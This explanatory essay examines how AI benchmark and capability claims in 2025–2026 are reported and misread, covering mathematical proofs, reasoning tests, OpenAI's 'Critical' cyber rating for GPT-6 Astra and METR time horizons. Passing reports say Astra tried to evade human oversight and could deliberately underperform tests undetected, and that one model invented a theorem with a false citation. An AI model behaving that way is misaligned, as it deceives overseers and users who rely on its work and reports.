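Companies and journals often give reporters material early under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. This gives reporters time to read a technical document and call an outside expert. But they know their competitors will publish as soon as the embargo ends, so anyone who takes another day to check a claim will publish after them.

An early draft can also change, as OpenAI's did before the launch of GPT-6 Astra. According to Forlini, the post became widely available almost two hours later than planned, so a reporter with a finished story could not easily check it against the final version.

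Some companies also give selected users early access. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that OpenAI invited him and four other developers to its headquarters before it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. He signed a non-disclosure agreement and a video release, then spent a couple of paid hours trying the model while a professional crew filmed him. OpenAI used the footage in a promotional video.

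Early testers have an outsized influence because few other people can describe the model on its first day. In its coverage of the launch, Bloomberg quoted Willison's remark that GPT-5 was his "new favorite model". He had published the terms of his visit, and his praise came with caveats. A blogger at Birchtree argued that taking part in the launch had influenced one early tester's impressions, even if he sincerely believed otherwise. The blogger thought professional reporters were better than influencers at setting aside the excitement of taking part. This is plausible, but a reviewer may also praise a model simply because he likes it.

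A company can keep giving reporters access to its executives after a launch goes badly. A columnist at Platformer reported that OpenAI offered an on-the-record dinner with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other executives after users had objected to GPT-5's launch and the sudden removal of older models. Reporters could ask about the problems at the dinner, but OpenAI chose when to hold it and whom to invite.

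Reporters often don't write their own headlines. Adams and colleagues coded headlines separately from the main text because sub-editors, who are one step further from the press release, normally write them. A reporter can therefore write "on this benchmark" in the first paragraph and the headline may still omit it. Online, one story may have several headlines. The Next Web gave Stan (2026), *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath*, one headline on the page and another for links on social media. Someone who sees only the link may never read the article's caveats.

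Corrections have trouble reaching people who read the original claim. The University of Reading put its note about the word "supercomputer" at the foot of its own release, and The Next Web published its correction about Astra's harness as a separate article. Neither correction could change stories that other outlets had already copied or rewritten. Readers who remember the claim have little reason to return to the page, and a search may still lead to the uncorrected version.

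### A 59 per cent "hallucination rate"

In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had a "hallucination rate" of 59 per cent at its highest effort setting. (A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.) The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) explains that the figure measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. A reader could easily take it to mean that 59 per cent of all the model's answers were false.

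The exact formula is on another page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is calculated only over questions the model did not answer correctly. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, the rate applies to the other 40, and 59 per cent of those is about 24 wrong answers. The remaining 16 are partial answers or questions the model declined to answer. A newspaper that reported "Astra makes up 59 per cent of its answers" would have more than doubled the true share.

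The figure of 60 correct answers is invented, and Astra's real total was probably higher. Artificial Analysis ranked Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 for correct answers, and the older Claude Fable 5.1 got 68 per cent right on the same version of the test. If Astra got 68 out of 100 questions right, a rate of 59 per cent on the other 32 would mean about 19 wrong answers.

The hallucination rate can rank two models in the wrong order if the number of correct answers is left out. A second model with 20 correct answers out of 100 and a hallucination rate of 40 per cent would give 32 wrong answers (0.40 × 80). It would have a better rate than the model with 60 correct answers but make more mistakes.

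Artificial Analysis has a good reason for measuring guesses in this way. If a test rewards correct answers but doesn't penalise wrong ones, a model should always guess. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the firm's test, argues that this has encouraged developers to build models that make up facts. The firm therefore also publishes a net score, which adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong one. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent, which together imply about 59 correct and 5 wrong answers in 100, if partial answers score zero. Astra's tendency to guess is therefore a real weakness, even though the 59 per cent figure is easy to misread.

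Different testers also use the same name for results from different tests. In September OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent for its earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, on an internal test. That figure isn't comparable with the 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, because both the model and the questions were different. Scores from a single tester can also fall without the models getting worse. In October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores.

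### The journalists' reply

In journalists' defence, sceptical coverage often appears within a day of a launch. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Met With Mixed Reviews, Confusion in First Day* (2025) came out the day after that model's launch. Fortune published Forlini's comparison of the changing scores the day after Astra's launch. That same day, the French trade site LeMagIT reported that independent testers had tempered OpenAI's claims, finding no major advance overall but a large reduction in hallucinations. In these cases reporters supplied qualifications that the company had left out or made hard to find.

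A sceptical article written quickly can still miss the most important qualification. Stan's article, also from the day after Astra's launch, said in its main headline that OpenAI admitted its model sometimes tried to evade human oversight. That was an important caveat, but the article also reported that Astra had reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3 without mentioning that the result depended on the harness, a fact The Next Web later acknowledged.

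Critical reporting can also have funders with a stake in the subject. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* describes Tarbell, a centre that funds early-career technology journalists. Its backers include Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, which manages money from a co-founder of Facebook and has long been concerned about AI safety. Tarbell says it supports independent journalism and wants to hold AI companies to account. Its funding does not make the stories inaccurate, but readers should know about it, as they should when a company has paid for a reviewer's time.

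## Which claims held up, and when did reports understate the machine?

The claims that have held up best are in mathematics, where AI systems in 2026 solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and computers checked many of the proofs. Reports of failure have sometimes been as misleading as reports of success. A test in which the best system solved at least six of ten research problems was presented to the public as a win for humans, and an exam built from questions that AI had already got wrong was taken as a sign of how little AI knew.

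A mathematical proof can be judged without a human baseline. If the proof is valid, the theorem is true, regardless of who or what found the proof, how many attempts it took or what a typical professor would have scored.

### Ten "unsolved" problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a public website. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", Fortune reported. He had marked problems as "open" when he did not know of a paper that solved them, and GPT-5 had found existing papers with solutions.

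According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open", which was accurate. Weil's later post changed this to "previously unsolved" and added that the problems had been open for decades. The error was in Weil's reporting, and he deleted the post.

Some of the criticism then went too far. Olson (2025) wrote in a Bloomberg column, *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". But Sellke had not presented the solutions as GPT-5's own, and the model had found papers that the keeper of the list had missed. Finding such papers is useful to mathematicians, who could otherwise spend months on a problem that somebody has already solved.

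### Proofs that a computer can check

By the following summer, AI systems were solving problems that nobody had solved. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be one unit apart. In July the number theorist Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when certain algebraic transformations can be reversed. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

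The Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the steps before it. The written version runs to more than 250,000 pages, which nobody could referee in the usual way. Instead, volunteers checked it within a day, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written for Lean.)

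The people checking the proof first made sure that the code stated the right theorem, since even a correct proof of the wrong statement would be useless. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved that exact statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, also accepted the proof.

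This kind of evidence doesn't depend on trusting whoever announces it. Alpöge released the proof the day after Anthropic's stock market listing, and some people suspected a commercial motive. He admitted that the timing was terrible but denied the motive, according to 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. Readers could check the proof by running the code themselves, whereas a benchmark score would have left them wondering what the company had omitted.

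A checked proof does not show how much of the work the machine did. Alpöge says he chose the direction, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to one that might let him combine two ideas. Claude supplied an important idea near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The headline "AI proves the Riemann hypothesis" would therefore leave out Alpöge, a mathematician who had been drawn to the problem since he was a student.

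A proof also doesn't show how often AI succeeds. The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not". OpenAI's October 2026 release is a rare case where both numbers are known. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company tried about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases, so the full solutions amount to about 6 per cent of the problems tried. About 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three other proofs or earlier versions and repaired 14.

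*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five AI models on 68 problems that were still open in August 2026 and counted failures as well as successes. The problems were chosen for their interest and difficulty. The models had a budget of $300 per problem and had to work without human help and write their proofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, a score of 3 per cent, and the others solved none. That score can make the result look worse than it is, because no mathematician was known to have solved either problem.

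### Gold at the olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad also asks for proofs, but people mark them. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that one of its language models had reached gold-medal standard. Each model solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points, under the same time limit as the students: two sessions of four and a half hours. Roughly one in ten students scored that high.

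The olympiad's coordinators graded Google's answers using the same criteria as for the students, while OpenAI hired three former medallists, who had to agree on each mark, and published its proofs. The difference mattered because 35 was also the lowest score that earned gold, so losing a single point would have meant silver. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind, OpenAI's competitor, made this point and argued that nobody could claim a medal without the official marking guidelines, which were not public. But other mathematicians could read OpenAI's proofs, and the five solutions held up.

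The companies also quarrelled over when to announce their results, though this does not affect the scores. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, the day of the closing ceremony, and Google waited until 21 July. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said his company had respected the organisers' request to let experts verify the results and the students enjoy their success first. An olympiad coordinator said that AI companies had been asked to wait a week and called OpenAI's announcement rude. OpenAI replied that it had consulted one organiser, who asked it only to wait until after the ceremony, and that it had done so.

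This is one of the fairest comparisons between AI and people, because hundreds of skilled students took the same exam in the same amount of time. The conditions were not fully equal, since the companies did not disclose how much computing power they used. Neither model solved the sixth problem, which a few students did.

### "Humans won"

Three outlets covered the second round of First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI on real research problems. *Scientific American* ran *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* in June 2026 (Howlett, 2026). *Nature*'s headline was *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), and Gulf News went further with *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* (Husain).

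*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of four AI systems on ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. The organisers ran the systems themselves, allowing 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts then graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. An answer passed if it was "essentially flawless" or needed only minor revisions, a standard similar to that for journal submissions.

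No human took this test, and the human score was ten out of ten because the organisers had accepted only problems that their authors had solved. A specialist in one field would probably have struggled with most of the other nine problems, which ranged from computability to stochastic equations. The claim "Humans outperform AI" therefore compares each system with the combined work of more than a dozen specialists on problems they chose themselves.

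The authors also had much more time than the model. The two who set the lattice theory problem described a serious effort over four to five months, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11. This comparison overstates the model's advantage, because the mathematicians had to find the right question as well as answer it. But a "C–" suggests a mediocre pupil, which is a strange way to describe a system that can solve such a problem.

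The choice of problems and entrants also lowered the scores. Before the test, the authors tried their problems on several leading models, and none solved any of the final ten. The organisers dropped two other problems because AI had found a route to the answer in existing papers. They also allowed only publicly available models, which excluded Google's specialised system, Aletheia, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Both rules were sensible because the organisers wanted new problems and systems that other mathematicians could use, but they meant that the test did not measure the best existing AI.

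First Proof's third round, in October 2026, had a similar design and allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages. The table shows results for the main systems in both rounds. The harnesses call one or more models repeatedly and check the models' answers.

| System | Round | Problems solved | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus | June | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA's harness | June | 5 | $4,799 |
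| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | June | 5 | $117 |
| Princeton's harness | June | 1 | $1,014 |
| ProofCouncil | October | 9 | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 7 | $36 |
| A harness using Kimi K3, an open-weight model | October | 0 | About $2,000 |

ProofCouncil's June score could be counted as seven. Errors on OpenAI's servers kept it from returning an answer to the lattice problem, which the organisers thought it would plausibly have solved, since its underlying model did so alone. In October, each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, according to First Proof (2026), so June's headlines were out of date within four months.

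The mathematicians who refereed the answers found that AI systems did best on problems that resembled published work, though some of the systems' arguments were new. ProofCouncil solved a problem about a stochastic equation by a different method from the problem's authors, who had spent four to five weeks on it. It also proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. The systems often explained routine steps in great detail and hard ones too briefly. On a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made up a theorem that matched the one it had to prove, attributed it to a real paper and deduced the answer from it.

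Some of the passing answers also borrowed from earlier work in ways that would have got a human into trouble. Several solutions to one problem closely followed an earlier paper by the man who had set the problem, and one copied the paper's labels and terminology without citing it. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said in Moskowitz's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions". His colleague Nikhil Srivastava pointed out that mathematicians also choose questions and develop the ideas needed to answer them, and that AI had so far shown an aptitude only for answering questions. These are better reasons than the score to say that mathematicians were still ahead in June.

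Howlett's article covered many of these points and judged the systems useful but deeply flawed assistants. Others made errors when they retold the story. Husain wrote that no model had "matched the standard of a top human mathematician", although nobody had measured such a standard. 王 (2026), in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*, a Chinese account of the *Nature* article, reported that four problems went unsolved. The true number was three, while the best system failed to solve four. Other reporters did not present the results as a contest. For example, Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests AI on unpublished mathematics problems* simply reported that seven of the ten problems had received at least one correct solution.

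### An exam made of questions that AI got wrong

Humanity's Last Exam had low scores built into it, because the organisers tried every question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model answered correctly, according to an article from the University of Sydney. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed its 2,500 questions, on subjects from hummingbird anatomy to the pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew. When the exam came out in early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7 per cent and its strongest model, o1, scored 8 per cent.

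Suppose a model can answer 6,000 of 10,000 difficult questions, and an examiner keeps only the 4,000 it can't answer. The model now scores zero, or perhaps a few points by luck on a second attempt, though it could answer 60 per cent of the original set. Readers can learn almost nothing from this score about how much the model knows, because the examiner removed the questions it could answer.

Selecting questions this way is reasonable for a benchmark that has to last, because a test on which every model scores 95 per cent cannot show improvement. But people can misread the first score as a grade. In January 2026, the University of Sydney article was headlined *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, when the best model listed had scored 38.3 per cent. The exam has no pass mark, and no single person could answer most of its questions either.

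In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent with tools. The rise from 8 per cent in less than two years is real progress, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because tools can help a model look things up and calculate. The rise also looks a little steeper because the examiners chose questions that the models of 2024 got wrong. A new model with the same overall ability but different gaps in its knowledge would have scored higher than those models did. That effect can't plausibly account for most of the 66-point gain.

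The exam's creators had said from the start that a high score alone would not indicate artificial general intelligence or an ability to do independent research. Low scores were likewise never evidence that AI lacked these abilities.

### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known report of failure in 2025 came from an Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, published that June. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave "reasoning" models, which write out a long train of thought before answering, four kinds of puzzle that could be made steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write shorter trains of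 thought, although they had room for longer ones.

*The Guardian* put the Apple paper's phrase "complete accuracy collapse" in its headline. A column there by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, ran under a headline about AIs that "break down over puzzles a child can do". A child can solve the Tower of Hanoi with three or four discs. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. The Apple researchers did not test any people, so their results don't show how many adults or children could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake.

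The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, by Alex Lawsen, who listed the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author. It objected that the models could not write answers long enough for the largest towers. If each move takes about ten tokens, fifteen discs need more than 300,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. Models could solve the fifteen-disc puzzle when asked instead for a short program that would print the moves. The reply also pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three have no solution, yet the researchers had marked the models wrong for not finding one.

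Lawsen later said that he had written the reply as a joke and that it contained mistakes. He was right that some of the puzzles were impossible, and marking them as failures was a measurement error. The output limit explains less, because a ten-disc puzzle needs only about 10,000 tokens and the models were already failing at around that size.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025), a more careful follow-up, partly supported both sides. The models worked through the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer was no longer a problem, but they still had trouble at about eight discs. They could, however, handle solvable river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs. The Apple paper had therefore found a real weakness in carrying out long procedures by hand, but the evidence did not show that the models' reasoning was an illusion. The Apple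 results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, one of which supplied a key step in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Does this amount to general intelligence?

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at UC San Diego argued in *Nature* that AI had already reached human-level general intelligence. Their essay, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, applied the standard people use for each other. People judge a colleague's intelligence by what she can do across a range of subjects, without examining her brain or expecting her to be perfect or to know every field. The researchers argued that language models meet this standard because they can pass a Turing test, win olympiad gold, help to prove theorems and write working programs. They also argued that many common objections would exclude some people too, or concern how a system acquired its abilities rather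 than whether it has them.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied that the same answer can come from very different processes, and that the process matters when conditions change. In one study they cite, language models often matched people's ratings of how reliable news sources were. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers. In another, medical models stayed accurate when key information was missing, which suggests they were not using it. They then became unstable after small changes to the questions. A high score earned this way would not predict how a system behaves outside the test.

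They also accused Chen and colleagues of changing the definition of AGI, which originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. In their view, no set of benchmark results can establish such competence. This is a fair objection to any claim based on a list of achievements, and it is stronger here because the model that won olympiad gold for OpenAI was not the one that passed the San Diego Turing test.

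Other parts of the reply are less convincing now. It played down mathematical results as correct proofs of "isolated open problems" and argued that they mostly recombined existing techniques. It was written before the autumn of 2026, and the Riemann hypothesis is hard to describe as obscure or minor. The reply also cites forecasts of small economic gains from AI, but these depend on how quickly firms adopt the technology as well as what it can do.

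The argument about process is strongest where nobody can check the answer. It hardly matters how Claude arrived at its suggestion for the Riemann proof, because Lean would have rejected a false step. A doctor who asks a model for a diagnosis has no program to check it, and must rely on the model's judgement in a case that may differ from every case it was tested on. Chen and colleagues can reply that patients rely on human doctors in the same way, but people have much more experience of how human experts fail than of how these systems do.

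## What happens when such claims reach a safety decision?

AI companies decide in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to use or release without extra protection. They test each new model and add the protection if a result reaches one of these capability thresholds. A risk assessor needs to know the most that a determined user could get out of one model, whereas a buyer choosing between two models needs results obtained under equal conditions. The same high score can therefore be appropriate for a safety decision but misleading in an advertisement.

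### Capability thresholds

One example of a threshold from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is the ability to help people "with basic technical backgrounds" create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates models "High" or "Critical" in several fields. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, create "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-protected critical systems in real use. A zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

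Both thresholds concern whether a model could replace a human expert, and neither requires it to beat one. Someone with basic training who wants to build a weapon currently needs help from specialists, who are scarce and can refuse. A model could remove that obstacle even if it were worse than the average specialist. The Forum describes one way to test for this, which is to have novices attempt a simulated version of the task with and without a model and compare how often they succeed.

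Governments have often used a cruder threshold, the amount of computing that went into training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such laws largely assume models improve through more pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Companies had already begun to make models more capable in other ways, such as letting them reason for longer before answering.

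### How OpenAI rated Astra "Critical"

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September 2026, two days before it released GPT-6 Astra, but the process had begun almost four weeks earlier. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company announced that after a few days of tests it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. On that basis alone, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's network access, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

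OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence for replacing "cannot rule out" with a definite rating. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on known flaws. Concerned about contamination, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this version Astra scored 39.0 per cent, according to OpenAI's launch figures, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored at most 11.5 per cent. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

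Experts then tried the model on a well-protected browser and operating system. The model built one attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. These results are much closer to what the threshold describes than any benchmark score is. But the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the announcement describes only one browser and one operating system, so outsiders cannot check the inference from these two to "many".

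OpenAI can still release a model with a Critical rating, but only with safeguards it judges sufficient. The framework required some of these safeguards even for use inside the company, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For the public release, OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and added monitoring that can stop a task automatically.

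### The fair score and the highest score

OpenAI noted beside its exploit results that Astra had achieved them with "Daybreak Blue access", a special arrangement for cybersecurity work, rather than the settings ordinary customers get. That would be a good reason to distrust the numbers in an advertisement, but it is the better setting for a risk decision, because an attacker might steal the model or find a way round its refusals. Similarly, the harness behind the 99.9 per cent, one of Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, made the comparison with Sol unfair, but any developer can use its two features, so a risk assessor should assume that attackers will.

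Attackers can also try again. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 20 would get at least one past the model about 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.915²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences behind the model's refusals. Even so, an average refusal rate overstates the model's safety against a persistent attacker. In another test, OpenAI therefore gives the model a pass on a series of attacks only if it provides no harmful help in any of them.

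The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains that companies justify a release partly by putting an upper bound on the risk. If a model fails an easier version of a dangerous task despite testers' best efforts to get it to succeed, it probably cannot do the dangerous one. A high score on the easier task removes that reassurance, though it does not prove that the model is dangerous. Something like this happened to OpenAI on 7 August.

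The argument fails if the testers did not try hard enough. A forum post about Anthropic's earlier *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* argued that the British government's testers had apparently received only limited access, and that users with more time and newer techniques might find abilities the testers had missed. Test conditions can also hide ability. For example, a limit on turns roughly halved Sol's score on the newer ExploitBench. A capable model might also fail on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection when the company pushed it to evade its monitors.

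Not every high score is suitable for a safety decision. If a model scored highly because it had better tools or more attempts, the score is still relevant, since a user could get the same result the same way. But if the model had memorised the answers, its score is weak evidence of danger, because an attacker who needs a new exploit gains little from an old one. Astra's 39.0 per cent on recent flaws is therefore more useful to a risk assessor than its 100 per cent on older ones.

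### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting, Medeiros and colleagues published in April 2025, produced the best-known human-level claim with direct safety implications. Its 322 questions, written with the help of dozens of virologists, cover practical laboratory problems, such as working out why an experiment failed, and many include pictures. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent and did better than 94 per cent of the virologists.

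The virologists were a stronger human baseline than Microsoft's doctors because they were specialists and could look things up. Their average of 22.1 per cent is low partly because of the scoring. Each question lists several statements, and test-takers get credit only if they select every true statement and no false one. Someone who judges each of six statements correctly 80 per cent of the time would get the whole question right only about 26 per cent of the time (0.8⁶). The low average therefore does not mean that virologists are usually wrong about their own work.

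*Time* magazine's headline was "AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears". The model had answered written questions, not worked in a laboratory, and the questions already described the problem and listed possible answers. A novice with a failed experiment would have to notice what was wrong, describe it to the model and then carry out the advice by hand.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial by the research group Active Site, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks related to virology, some with the help of language models and others with only the internet. About 5.2 per cent of those with language models and 6.6 per cent of those without completed the central tasks, or roughly four people against five. These numbers are far too small to rule out a useful effect, and the group with language models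 did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about those of late 2026. But it shows that a model can outscore experts on questions about laboratory work without making novices much better at doing it.

### False alarms

If assessors always use the highest score, they will sometimes raise the alarm about a model that turns out to be harmless. After enough false alarms, officials and employees may start to ignore the warnings. The precautions also have drawbacks. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including by people who defend computer systems.

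A precaution is worth taking if

p × H > C

where p is the chance that the model really has the dangerous ability, H is the harm that the precaution would prevent and C is its cost. If the harm is 200 times the cost, the precaution is justified whenever p is above 0.5 per cent. In that case, nearly all the alarms could be false and still be worth raising. The objection is right that C includes lost attention, which may grow with every false alarm, so assessors cannot ignore it.

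Using a lower score would not solve this problem, because it would also hide the real dangers. It is better to act in stages, as OpenAI did in August, when it imposed restrictions based on early results and then paid for expert tests before confirming the rating. The Virology Capabilities Test could similarly be a reason to run an expensive trial with novices, but not a substitute for one. Assessors can also explain that the score is the highest they could get from the model, not what a typical user will see.

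The objection is strongest against scores inflated by contamination or cheating, since these cause alarm without showing anything a user could repeat. It also applies to companies that want their products to seem powerful, since a "Critical" rating can serve as publicity. Evidence that outsiders can confirm helps with this problem. OpenAI was reporting the two new flaws that Astra found to the software's maintainers, who can check whether they are real.

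### METR's time horizon

Several safety decisions depend on how much work, especially AI research, a model can do without help. The most widely used measure is METR's "time horizon". This is the length of task that a model is likely to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes METR's chart of time horizons as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence for governments.

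To calculate a time horizon, METR first pays professionals to do its tasks and takes an average of the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model on the same tasks, normally six times each, and fits a curve of this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50 per cent. If k were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed at 80 per cent of three-hour tasks.

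News stories often turn findings about task length into broader claims about ability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that AI was "getting twice as good" about every seven months. The length of the tasks AI could complete had doubled, which does not mean that its ability had doubled. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

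Other readers take the chart as a forecast about jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing screenshots of it to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the office workforce. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects several such readings:

- A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for two hours. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.
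- It does not cover all two-hour intellectual work. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check.
- The human times are closer to those of a new employee or freelancer than to those of someone who already knows the project.
- Success half the time is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

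The estimates became much less certain in 2026 as models approached the limit of METR's tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR first reported about 14.5 hours but lowered the estimate after finding a mistake in its calculations, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Metavert also reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, review found at least 16 per cent of apparent successes to be illegitimate. In May METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

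METR's next update, on 20 November, added much longer tasks, with the results reported in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with just over threefold at the earlier doubling time of seven months. The headline omits that the tasks are mostly well-defined technical work and that models succeed at tasks of this length half the time.

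The rest of Faisal's headline, that AI "Still Fails the Judgment Test", refers to another part of the update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff did not consider any of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a similar result for work done by Epoch AI's own staff, with none of six models meeting the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

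A risk assessor can still use the time horizon, but should not treat a 50 per cent success rate as a natural threshold. One success in ten at a month-long task may be enough if a computer can check the result, while even 80 per cent may be too low if the result is hard to check.

### A limit measured in perplexity

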